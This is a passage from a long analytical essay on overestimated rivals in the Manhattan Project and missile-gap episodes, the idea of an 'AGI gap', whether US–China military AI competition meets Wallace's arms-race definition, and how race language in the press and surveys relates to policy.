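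In the same month, the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961. Kaplan points out that the forecast for Soviet bombers had also been 500, and argues that Air Force Intelligence in effect reused the number for missiles. Analysts could then keep assuming that Soviet leaders wanted a force big enough to attack the United States.

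Such a force would have been very dangerous because most American nuclear weapons were on bombers, and planners thought that 100 Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all the bombers' bases. The Soviet Union might then have attacked without fearing much retaliation, or used the threat of an attack to get its way.

Over the next four years the agencies kept lowering their figures and arguing about them. Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, recorded most of the dispute in a secret history that Bird and Bird also reprint. A CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961), lists the positions that the agencies had taken in 1960. The table compares successive estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have ready on launchers in mid-1961, except that the main figure in the September 1961 estimate is for that month.

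| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Low end of the range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | No printed dissent | About 50 |
| Later analysis | 4 | | |

Aerial photography might have ended the argument over the missile gap sooner. But on 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane sent to photograph several places, including Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the CIA suspected there was a missile base, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. That August an American satellite called Corona brought back more usable film than all 24 U-2 flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had hardly any ICBMs.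 By September satellite photographs had shown that many suspected bases were not missile sites, and the agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs.

### Four missiles or twenty-five

Belfield quotes Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, in which Ellsberg wrote that a new estimate in 1961 showed the Soviet Union had "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. Belfield dates this estimate to 7 June 1961.

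The declassified text of that estimate, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives a very different number, 50 to 100 operational Soviet launchers, although the agencies admitted that they could not confirm the location of any outside the test range. Only the Army and Navy thought there were no more than a few. Ellsberg himself gave a later date in an interview with The Real News, saying that he heard the figure in September 1961, when someone at the Pentagon broke security rules and told him about the new satellite evidence.

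The September estimate is closer to Ellsberg's figure of four but still higher. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The low end allowed for a few launchers at the test range and at one operational base, "perhaps Plesetsk". The high end allowed for bases that the satellites had missed, because the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the likely areas. Ellsberg's figure seems to have included only the missiles at one site.

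Later evidence supports Ellsberg's figure of four, though American officials in 1961 could not have been sure of it. According to the history by Parkinson and Potter, the CIA studied the whole Soviet programme and concluded that there had been four operational launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. The figure of forty American missiles also comes from Ellsberg's memoir, and it is plausible given the earlier plan for 65. It puts the United States ahead by ten to one on Ellsberg's count of Soviet missiles and by between 1.6 to one and four to one on the official range, so there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour on either count.

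Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made the government's new confidence public on 21 October 1961, in a speech that Ellsberg had influenced. It showed Soviet leaders that the United States had seen through their bluff. Belfield thinks the speech may have done harm, because it came during a Communist Party congress and only four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany. Soviet leaders may have taken it as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield also describes the 30 October explosion of the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear weapon ever tested, as part of the immediate Soviet response. But Khrushchev had already announced a test of that size to the congress on 17 October, so the speech cannot have caused it.

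### How the errors lasted

Soviet secrecy forced American analysts to guess. In an annex to the June 1961 estimate, they noted that the Soviets would not name test sites that Western newspapers mentioned freely, and moved missile equipment at night. The armed forces used disguised addresses, apparently so that soldiers' telegrams would not reveal where missile units were.

Secrecy does not explain why the guesses were so high. Greg Thielmann, a former US intelligence official, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that people were comparing the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build. The Pentagon did not begin to present estimates of what the Soviet Union probably would do until January 1960.

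Analysts also struggled to interpret missing evidence. By August 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs, although the American company Convair thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. CIA scientists noticed how few tests there were, but the agency kept its forecast for more than a year, partly because it had nothing to replace it with. Some officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, gave briefings claiming that the Soviet Union was hiding the missing missiles in barns and medieval monasteries, which photographs of empty fields could not disprove.

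The armed services had money at stake in the estimates of Soviet missiles. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, most of which would belong to the Air Force. The Army and Navy wanted a bigger share of the same budget, so they had reason to guess low. Their estimates were the most accurate, but their interest made them easy to dismiss, and Ellsberg told The Real News that his Air Force colleagues called them treasonous. The Navy may have been right about the missiles partly because it habitually underrated Soviet technology. Its head of intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

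After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the national estimates to outside contractors, so RAND got its figures from the Air Force. RAND's analysts checked their conclusions by assuming a smaller Soviet force, of 250 or even 150 missiles instead of 500. Kaplan writes that they thought this was a generous allowance because they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

Politicians had their own reasons to believe in the gap. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington, who hoped to run for president, took the complaint to Eisenhower. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate and 1960 presidential campaigns, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. He may have been sincere. Day concludes in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy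 knew the intelligence from July 1960, but that enough doubt remained for him to side legitimately with the Air Force.

Eisenhower never accepted that there was a missile gap. He had asked an aide what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him suspicious of the new claim. Some of his confidence came from U-2 photographs, but he would not tell Congress that the flights existed. His critics thought he was old and complacent.

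Thielmann recounts that Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that the real number mattered less than what Americans believed. The bluff also misled professionals at the CIA. Proctor and a colleague there had both read many such boasts, and in June 1959 they accepted as fact that mass production of ICBMs had begun.

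### Why the build-ups went on

Ellsberg thought the September figure should have made the government reconsider its whole policy. He reasoned that Soviet leaders had not attacked during the only years when a surprise attack might have disarmed the United States, so they could not have been as bent on conquest as he and his colleagues had supposed. Instead, he told The Real News, officials decided that the planned American forces were still adequate, without asking whether they were too large.

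The plan was for about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Air Force wanted far more. By Ellsberg's account, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, could not justify more than about 400 but believed Congress would revolt if he asked for fewer than 1,000. One of Kennedy's economic advisers also valued the programme because the government could speed it up in a recession. These reasons had nothing to do with how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

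Soviet plans did give the United States some reason to keep building. Belfield writes that the Soviet Union "decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958", but the September estimate describes a postponement. According to the State Department's text, the agencies judged that Soviet leaders had found their first ICBM too cumbersome to deploy widely and were waiting for a better one. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the later count was 91. They also believed 250 to 300 shorter-range missiles were already in place, most within reach of Europe. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had more than 100 working ICBM launchers, and about 220 counting those under construction, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of that year.

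This weakens Ellsberg's inference about Soviet aims, since a government waiting for a better missile may be just as ambitious as one that builds the first model. It does less to excuse the American build-up. A force of 1,000 missiles was out of proportion to a rival that would have about 100 two years later, and McNamara apparently thought so too. Of the decisions in these three episodes, the American build-up best fits Glaser's idea of suboptimal arming.

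Belfield told a commenter that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one, and gave biological weapons as an example. President Nixon closed the American programme in 1969, before it had built up much political support, while the Soviet programme grew into a large organisation whose members had careers to protect and could influence what their leaders believed about the United States. The Manhattan Project and the Minuteman programme were similarly entrenched once they were under way.

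### What Belfield had to guess

The documents show that American scientists and officials overestimated a rival's weapons in all three episodes. Some of Belfield's strongest claims are about how history would have gone without those errors, which the documents cannot establish.

Belfield thinks it plausible that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Belfield argues that the United States would not have rushed to build the bomb unless many scientists had called for it and volunteered, and that Congress would have been reluctant to spend 0.4 percent of GDP on it in peacetime. The Soviet Union needed only four years to catch up after the war because its spies had stolen so much from the Americans. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, Stalin would already have been dead, and the great powers might have agreed to control it.

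Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on all of them. Physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939, and British scientists were working on a bomb before Roosevelt approved the American programme. After 1945 the United States might have funded a bomb out of fear of the Soviet Union, as Groves's dinner conversation suggests. A delay of some years seems likely, but its length, and whether Stalin's successors would have accepted inspectors, are speculative.

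The claim about missiles is weaker. Belfield suggests that the missile gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. But the essay's timeline records a failed American ICBM test on 11 June 1957, more than two months before the first successful Soviet test. The United States was already building the missile when the scare began, and had its first ICBM in service by September 1959. The scare probably increased the number of missiles more than it hastened their invention. Bird and Bird credit the shock of 1957 with starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

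Belfield also suggests that the Gilpatric speech helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later by convincing Soviet leaders that Kennedy was a reckless militarist. That is possible, though Khrushchev had another motive for putting missiles in Cuba. He had few missiles that could reach the United States from the Soviet Union, but many medium-range ones that could reach it from Cuba.

### The "AGI gap"

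Belfield wrote about these episodes out of concern that, in the next few decades, well-meaning people who work on AI safety and policy may come to believe in an "AGI gap", meaning that a dangerous rival has a better than 10 percent chance of building AGI first. They might then campaign for a national sprint, which would cost about $84 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Belfield thought the most likely version was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended something close to this in 2024.

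If the rival was not racing, then racing would mainly bring forward a technology that nobody yet knew how to make safe. Belfield thought AI safety researchers resembled the staff of RAND in the late 1950s, who worked seventy-hour weeks and believed they understood the danger better than the president did. Ellsberg doubted he would live to collect a pension, so he did not join RAND's generous scheme, and Belfield had heard people in AI express the same doubt.

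The first of Belfield's three lessons is to make sure that there is a race before joining it. Governments could watch for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, track where large numbers of chips are in use, follow public spending, and spy. The missile gap is good evidence that such information is worth having, because a few months of satellite photographs did more to settle the dispute than four years of argument. But a rival's software is harder to check than its missiles, and Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warned that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to chase abilities that nobody has. A government that found no sign of a rival project would also struggle, as the CIA did, to tell whether the project was hidden or did not exist.

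The next lesson is to be careful about secrecy. Ellsberg came to think that his security clearances had misled him, because secret estimates felt like special insight but were only one service's opinion. Secrecy also kept dissent from people in power. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 other scientists signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb against Japan, and James Byrnes, the secretary of state, prevented it from reaching President Truman. Belfield adds that the government prolonged the myth of the missile gap by classifying the 1961 findings above top secret. The history is less clear on this point, because McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the columnist Joseph Alsop published the substance of the September estimate four days after the agencies approved it. The American build-up continued even though the public could read that there was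 no gap.

Belfield's remaining lesson is that scientists should not give up their power too easily. Governments cannot build an atomic bomb or an AGI without experts, so experts should not join a sprint merely because it seems inevitable, and can leave if the reason for it disappears. But the Manhattan Project went on without Rotblat, and nothing suggests that his resignation slowed it. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but kept working on it after the government overruled them. Scientists would have had to refuse in large numbers to make a difference, and the secrecy around Rotblat's departure was meant to prevent that. Belfield accepted that two cautionary tales could not settle how often governments make such mistakes. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American analysts in the later 1960s underestimated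 the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had earlier overestimated it.

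## Whether military AI competition meets the definition of an arms race

Belfield's history is about governments that misjudged a rival. A year earlier, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre had made the more basic argument that armed forces were not in an arms race over AI at all, mainly because they were spending too little on it. His argument relies on a 1979 definition of an arms race.

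### Wallace's definition

Michael Wallace wrote *Arms Races and Escalation* to find out whether arms races lead to war, while Americans were debating SALT II, a treaty to limit nuclear weapons. For each of 99 disputes between states, he took the rate at which each side had been arming, smoothed out sudden jumps, and multiplied the two rates together. The result was high only if both sides had been arming quickly at the same time. War broke out in 23 of the 28 disputes that followed such a build-up, compared with three of the other 71.

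As Scharre presents it, Wallace's definition has four conditions:

- The states have "roughly comparable" capabilities.
- Their foreign and defence policies are "heavily interdependent", so that each plans with the other in mind.
- Their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace took 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical average. In an arms race the rate is above 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.
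- The rivalry itself causes the growth, rather than something at home that has nothing to do with it.

A country that buys new technology for its armed forces is not automatically in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

Wallace's finding linking arms races to war is one reason to care whether AI competition fits the definition, though researchers no longer consider that link dependable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which still relies on Scharre's test, concludes that arms races do not reliably cause war, and that much depends on whether two states are reacting to each other or merely modernising in parallel.

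### Scharre's test

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions of comparable strength and interdependent policies but clearly failed the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the 2020 US defence budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total of over $700 billion.

Scharre admitted that estimates of military AI spending were crude. AI is harder to count than ships because it usually comes as part of something else. If an air force buys a drone with software that recognises vehicles, an analyst could count the price of the whole drone or only the software, and the budget may not list the software separately. Susanna Blume, who worked at the same think tank, counted $927 million for AI in the Pentagon's budget request for 2020, less than a fifth of Bloomberg's figure.

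Scharre deliberately left out private spending. Including it would make the total much larger, but most of it had nothing to do with weapons, so it would weaken the case for calling the competition an "arms" race. In an article for CEPA, James Lewis similarly describes AI as largely a business competition, and thinks company revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of who is ahead.

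### How fast AI spending was growing

The 0.7 percent figure is a share of the budget, but Wallace's condition is about growth, and a small share can grow very fast. The Pentagon's unclassified AI contracts came to just over $600 million in 2016 and over $800 million in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. For 2021 the Pentagon proposed to spend $2.5 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI*. The increase from 2016 to the 2021 proposal works out at about 33 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, which is faster than the most intense races Wallace had in mind. The figures leave out secret programmes and may not all count the same things, but only a very large error would bring the rate down to 10 percent.

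Scharre could reply that Wallace measured total military spending, not spending on one technology, and that AI spending was too small to affect the total much. AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in a single year, seven times Bloomberg's total, to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 percent to 10 percent. So Scharre was right that AI competition did not meet Wallace's definition in 2021. But almost no new technology could meet that definition until it had become one of the largest items in the budget, however fiercely two countries were competing.

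People often use "arms race" for a build-up in one kind of weapon. Scharre's first example is the warship race between Britain and Germany. He notes that scholars commonly look for rapid growth in either spending or military forces. By that looser test, the 33 percent matters more than the 0.7 percent, although one country's growth rate can't show that two countries were racing.

### The test in 2025 and 2026

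By 2026 the United States and China still met only the conditions for an arms race that Scharre had granted in 2021. They had become somewhat more comparable, with the United States spending 2.8 times as much on its military as China in 2025, down from 3.2 times the year before, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The table gives SIPRI's figures for total military spending, with changes adjusted for inflation. The yearly averages are calculated from its totals for 2016 to 2025.

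| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2025 | $954 billion | About $336 billion |
| Change from 2024 to 2025 | −7.5% | +7.4% |
| Average change per year, 2016–2025 | +1.2% | +5.5% |
| Share of GDP in 2016 | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Share of GDP in 2025 | 3.1% | 1.7% |

Neither the United States nor China increased military spending by more than 10 percent in 2025. American spending fell, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine. China's increase was its largest in a decade and was above Wallace's normal range, but China spent the same share of its economy on its military as in 2016. In the classic arms races Scharre describes, by contrast, both states devoted a growing share of their national wealth to weapons.

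China's true military spending is uncertain. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* compares the official 2025 budget of about $246.5 billion with outside estimates of $335 billion to $341 billion. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that the official budget omits classified programmes and undeclared research, which would be expected to include much military AI. Hidden spending affects the growth rate only if it grows faster or slower than the official budget, and it seems to have grown more slowly. In 2002 the Pentagon thought China might be spending up to four times its official budget, but by 2025 it estimated that spending was 32 to 63 percent above the official figure. The official budget has risen by an average of 10.3 percent a year since 2001, according to the Lowy Institute, which probably overstates how fast China has been arming.

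#### The $1.5 trillion request

American spending may soon rise sharply. SIPRI's Nan Tian expected the fall in 2025 to be short-lived because Congress had already approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, as Asia Pacific Defence Reporter notes. In April 2026 the Trump administration requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, 42 percent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). If Congress approved all of it, American growth would be far above Wallace's threshold.

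But $350 billion of the request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. MeriTalk puts the total increase at $445 billion, which implies a budget of about $1.055 trillion the year before. The remaining $1.15 trillion of the request would then be a rise of about 9 percent, before inflation. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) called the prospects for future reconciliation bills dim and said 2027 might be a one-year surge. Wallace smoothed his growth rates, so a single large budget would count for less than several in a row.

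It is also unclear how much of the increase was a response to China. The Department of the Air Force (2026) told Congress that its request would address shortfalls revealed by Epic Fury, that year's American campaign against Iran. Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) connected the spending on drones and air defences with the same war. President Trump promised that the larger budget would keep Americans safe "regardless of foe", according to The Star's *The AI race* (2026). Rivalry with China was part of the reason, since SIPRI lists deterring China among the main purposes of American investment in advanced weapons. China's spending has risen for 31 years in a row and supports a plan to modernise all its forces by 2035. This looks more like a long programme than a reaction to any recent American decision.

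#### Spending on AI itself

The Pentagon's planned spending on AI and drones has changed much more than its total spending. For 2027 it requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack. A year earlier it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The categories differ, and many drones contain little AI, but a fourfold rise in one year is hard to call ordinary modernisation.

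News reports gave more attention to the budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, an increase of about 24,000 percent. That figure is a poor guide to growth, because a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought all of the department's unmanned efforts together for the first time, so some of the money would have appeared elsewhere in earlier budgets. All but $1 billion of the request also depended on reconciliation.

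Computing is easier to identify as AI spending. The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of data centres and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. That is almost six times what Bloomberg counted for all AI research in 2020, and about 2 percent of the whole 2027 budget request.

Much less is known about China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and found that about 1.9 percent of its public contracts from April to November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests that the Chinese military sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024 for systems used in command, intelligence and targeting. These requests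 are good evidence of what its officers want to buy, but not of how fast its AI budget is growing. Wallace multiplied the growth rates of both sides, but only the American rate can be estimated for military AI.

A spending test may also miss a race in cheap technology. The three researchers described China's projects as "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation", according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre himself gave an example of a small sum changing the balance between two forces. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small drone boats packed with explosives and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

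#### The "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". In the memo, published as the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he wrote of "the AI arms race" and told commanders that "speed wins". The memo is useful evidence of what the department's leaders thought was driving them, though using the phrase does not put the department in an arms race.

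Hegseth did not name China or any other country in the published text. He wrote that the pace of commercial innovation in the American private sector was fuelling the race. Wallace excluded growth driven by domestic forces outside the rivalry, so by Hegseth's account part of the acceleration would not count as an arms race. Hegseth also planned to use the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were investing in AI, and wanted their newest models in military use within 30 days of public release. These plans make it harder to set private spending aside, as Scharre did in 2021. Companies may not be building weapons, but the armed forces can now use their products almost immediately, and most of the cost never appears in a defence budget.

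Scharre still held this view in the 2025 interview. He estimated that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition". In his view, getting a technology first, or even having the best version, matters less than working out how to use it, as armies once had to do with tanks and aeroplanes. Hegseth's instructions are partly consistent with this view. He called the competition an arms race, but he asked for measures of adoption rates, how often people used the systems, and how quickly the department could update them.

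### Other definitions

By 2019, writers had given very different definitions of an AI arms race. That year Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, published a law journal article titled *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?*

Some definitions have no spending threshold. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) describes arms races as interactive competitions in which rival states build up particular weapons, abilities or personnel over time. American and Chinese work on autonomous drones could well qualify if each side is responding to the other. The evidence for that is mixed. When Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained the 2027 request to reporters, he gave Ukraine, not China, as his example of what the United States had to learn from.

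Haner and Garcia (2019) use "arms race" for competition in autonomous weapons, and name the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the leading competitors. This avoids the problem that AI in general, like electricity, is not a weapon. But South Korea and the European Union are not rivals in Wallace's sense, since neither plans its forces mainly with the other in mind. Horowitz, writing for CNAS, uses the term just as loosely when he predicts many AI arms races.

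In a more recent article for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, Peter Quaranto wrote that the United States, China and other countries were racing to develop military AI, and that this was contributing to record military spending. World spending did reach a record in 2025, but SIPRI found that it grew by only 2.9 percent, the slowest rate since 2021. It grew fastest in Europe, where Russia's war on Ukraine is a more obvious cause than AI.

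The looser definitions fit ordinary usage better than Wallace's does. But under them, two rival armies that modernise at the same time will nearly always seem to be racing, so calling the situation an arms race tells us little about how dangerous it is. Wallace's finding about war also does not apply to races defined this loosely, because he counted only rapid build-ups on both sides.

### A security dilemma instead

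Scharre saw a security dilemma rather than an arms race. Drawing on Charles Glaser, he argued that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The problem is the rival's response, which may lead both countries to spend heavily without becoming safer, or change the character of war in a way that leaves both worse off. Scharre thought AI could change war in this way by making it too fast for people to control.

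#### A contest in speed

In 2016 Robert Work, who would later set up Project Maven, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. An army that preferred to keep people in charge might automate anyway to keep up, which would give its rival the same reason to automate further.

Machines already act alone in a small part of warfare. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, because a crew may have too little time to react. Scharre expects this part to grow over several decades, until swarms of drones on both sides are responding to each other faster than officers can follow. He compares the officers to coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general plan but can't intervene in the play. If the machines began to escalate a conflict,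 political leaders might struggle to stop it.

His main analogy is the stock market, where trading programs that act in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too quickly, but nobody has the authority to halt a war in the same way.

Scharre accepts that military AI competition resembles an arms race in the biological sense, in which predators and prey, such as cheetahs and gazelles, keep adapting to each other and neither gains a lasting advantage. This kind of race does not require any particular level of spending, so a country could join it by changing a setting in software it already owns.

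The evidence for a contest in speed is still thin. Armed forces have had air defences that can fire automatically for decades but have rarely used that mode in combat, and in October 2025 people were still remotely controlling most of the drones in Ukraine. Scharre also thinks American officers strongly want to keep people in control, but he expects this preference to last only until someone wins battles without human control.

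#### A race to the bottom on safety

Scharre's best example of rushed testing, a danger he had already described in *Killer Apps*, is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so that it can take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. Four V-22s crashed during development, killing 30 American service members. One of the dangers was *vortex ring state*, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. The programme planned 103 tests of this effect but, under pressure to stay on schedule, carried out only 33. In April 2000 a V-22 entered vortex ring state and crashed, killing 19 people.

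The V-22 example shows that a military can cut safety tests on an aircraft that carries its own troops, and that people can die as a result. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which had mattered more than "making sure we'd done all the testing we could", so the example isn't evidence that a foreign rival makes such cuts more likely. Scharre claims that fear of a rival would add to existing pressures. This is plausible, but the example doesn't show how much it would add.

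Other evidence suggests that armed forces would tolerate the extra risk. Accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces, and commanders treat such losses as an unavoidable part of preparing for war. Armed forces can also act hastily despite a slow bureaucracy. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

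AI makes adequate testing harder. The Pentagon's JASON scientific advisers wrote in 2017 that deep neural networks were immature in reliability, maintainability and several other respects, and that the usual ways of checking software might not work on them. In 2019, RAND researchers found that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI systems performed well and safely.

#### Scharre's remedies

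Scharre's most important recommendation was that the United States build the staff, methods and facilities to test AI systems properly and keep people in effective control of combat. It could do this without anyone else's agreement, and he thought its systems would work better as a result.

Scharre also wanted the United States to give other countries reasons to be careful. It could be more open about how it tests AI while keeping some details secret. Spending real money on safety research would be more convincing than statements, because a country that did not care about safety would be unlikely to pay for it. He repeated his advice that officials talk less about an arms race and open talks with Russia and China. He added joint declarations and codes of conduct to his suggestions, but warned that the two countries might not take part in good faith. In the 2025 interview he also suggested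 circuit breakers for military AI, although he said he did not know how anyone could put a speed limit on war in practice.

When Scharre wrote in 2021, the Pentagon seemed to be moving in the direction he favored. That May, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had ordered work on a framework for testing AI systems and monitoring them in use. In a 2026 memo, Hegseth instead listed "test and evaluation" among the "blockers" that the department had to eliminate where they held up experiments and the fielding of new systems. He also set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not written into law, and told commanders to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what their users intend.

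## Whether race language changed what governments did

When Pete Hegseth called AI competition an arms race in January 2026, he also ordered the American armed forces to adopt AI much faster. Critics who think race talk is self-fulfilling would expect the two to go together, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other.

Race language might lead officials to adopt a policy they would not otherwise have adopted. Officials might instead use it to justify a policy they had already chosen for other reasons. Or the language and the policy might have a common cause, such as a rival's impressive new model or an older fear of China. Calmer language would have prevented the policy only if race language caused it. If officials used race language as a justification, calmer language might still have made it harder to win support for the policy.

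LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* describes earlier cases in which the choice of analogy materially influenced policy decisions about the internet. It also lists 55 analogies that people have used for AI, so the race metaphor was one of many.

### Race language in the press

The best-known count of race language in the press is *Mainframes* (2020), by researchers at CSET. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for what they called the competition frame. This frame describes AI development as a race between two or more actors, which could be companies as well as governments. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted.

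The researchers also recorded why each writer or speaker used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for a change of policy or to criticise the frame itself. In the United States, those who used it to motivate action came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came most often from the French and Russian governments.

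The number of articles that used the race frame kept rising, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. That was two years before China's AI plan and Putin's remark, and before either superpower had a well-known AI strategy. The frame could still have affected policy, because AI coverage was growing so quickly that a reader in 2019 would have come across more race articles than a reader in 2015.

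Two of the three outlets serve foreign policy specialists. For a broader picture, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 1,702 used the competition frame. In 2020 it appeared in 1.3 percent of AI articles, more than twice the share of any other frame they studied (killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush). The competition frame's share had again peaked in 2015 and then levelled out. Framing had become more varied in specialist outlets, while general outlets seemed to be converging on the competition frame. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that talk among specialists between 2012 and 2015 might have spread to the wider public.

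These percentages are probably too low. The search picked up an article only if it mentioned AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry". The researchers checked 250 articles in which the search had found no frame, and six of them used one. At that rate the search missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found for all four frames together. Many of the races it found may have been commercial, since 380 of the 1,702 uses came from PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases.

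Counts of race language vary widely with the method used. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) counted the competition frame in 3,957 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019. Imbrie and colleagues found it 105 times in the same newspaper over nine years. The trend within either study may be informative, but nobody has a dependable figure for how common race language was.

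Schiff also looked at Twitter, where members of Congress posted 1,477 tweets about AI in those three years. About 13 percent used the competition frame, compared with 28 percent for ethics and 28 percent for economic innovation. Only 4 percent of 4.9 million tweets by the public used the competition frame. Congress tended to tweet more about AI after the public did, but innovation was the only frame that followed this pattern. Public talk of a race therefore does not seem to have drawn Congress's attention to AI, although Schiff warns that this kind of analysis provides little evidence about causes.

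Tweets are also a poor guide to policy. Members of Congress tweeted about ethics twice as often as about competition, but Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* reviewed 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to events or statistics that pointed to social and ethical problems.

### Experiments on race arguments

Unlike a count of articles, an experiment can show whether race language changes anyone's mind, because the researcher randomly assigns what each person reads. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran the main experiment on this question as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans for GovAI, a research group then at the University of Oxford.

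All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three longer messages. A nationalist message argued that the United States should invest more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. A second message warned that both countries might rush to use weapons they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a third world war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who had said that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

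Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table combines those who agreed strongly and somewhat.

| Message | People | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49.4% | 48.5% |
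| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Risk of war and common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 51.2% |

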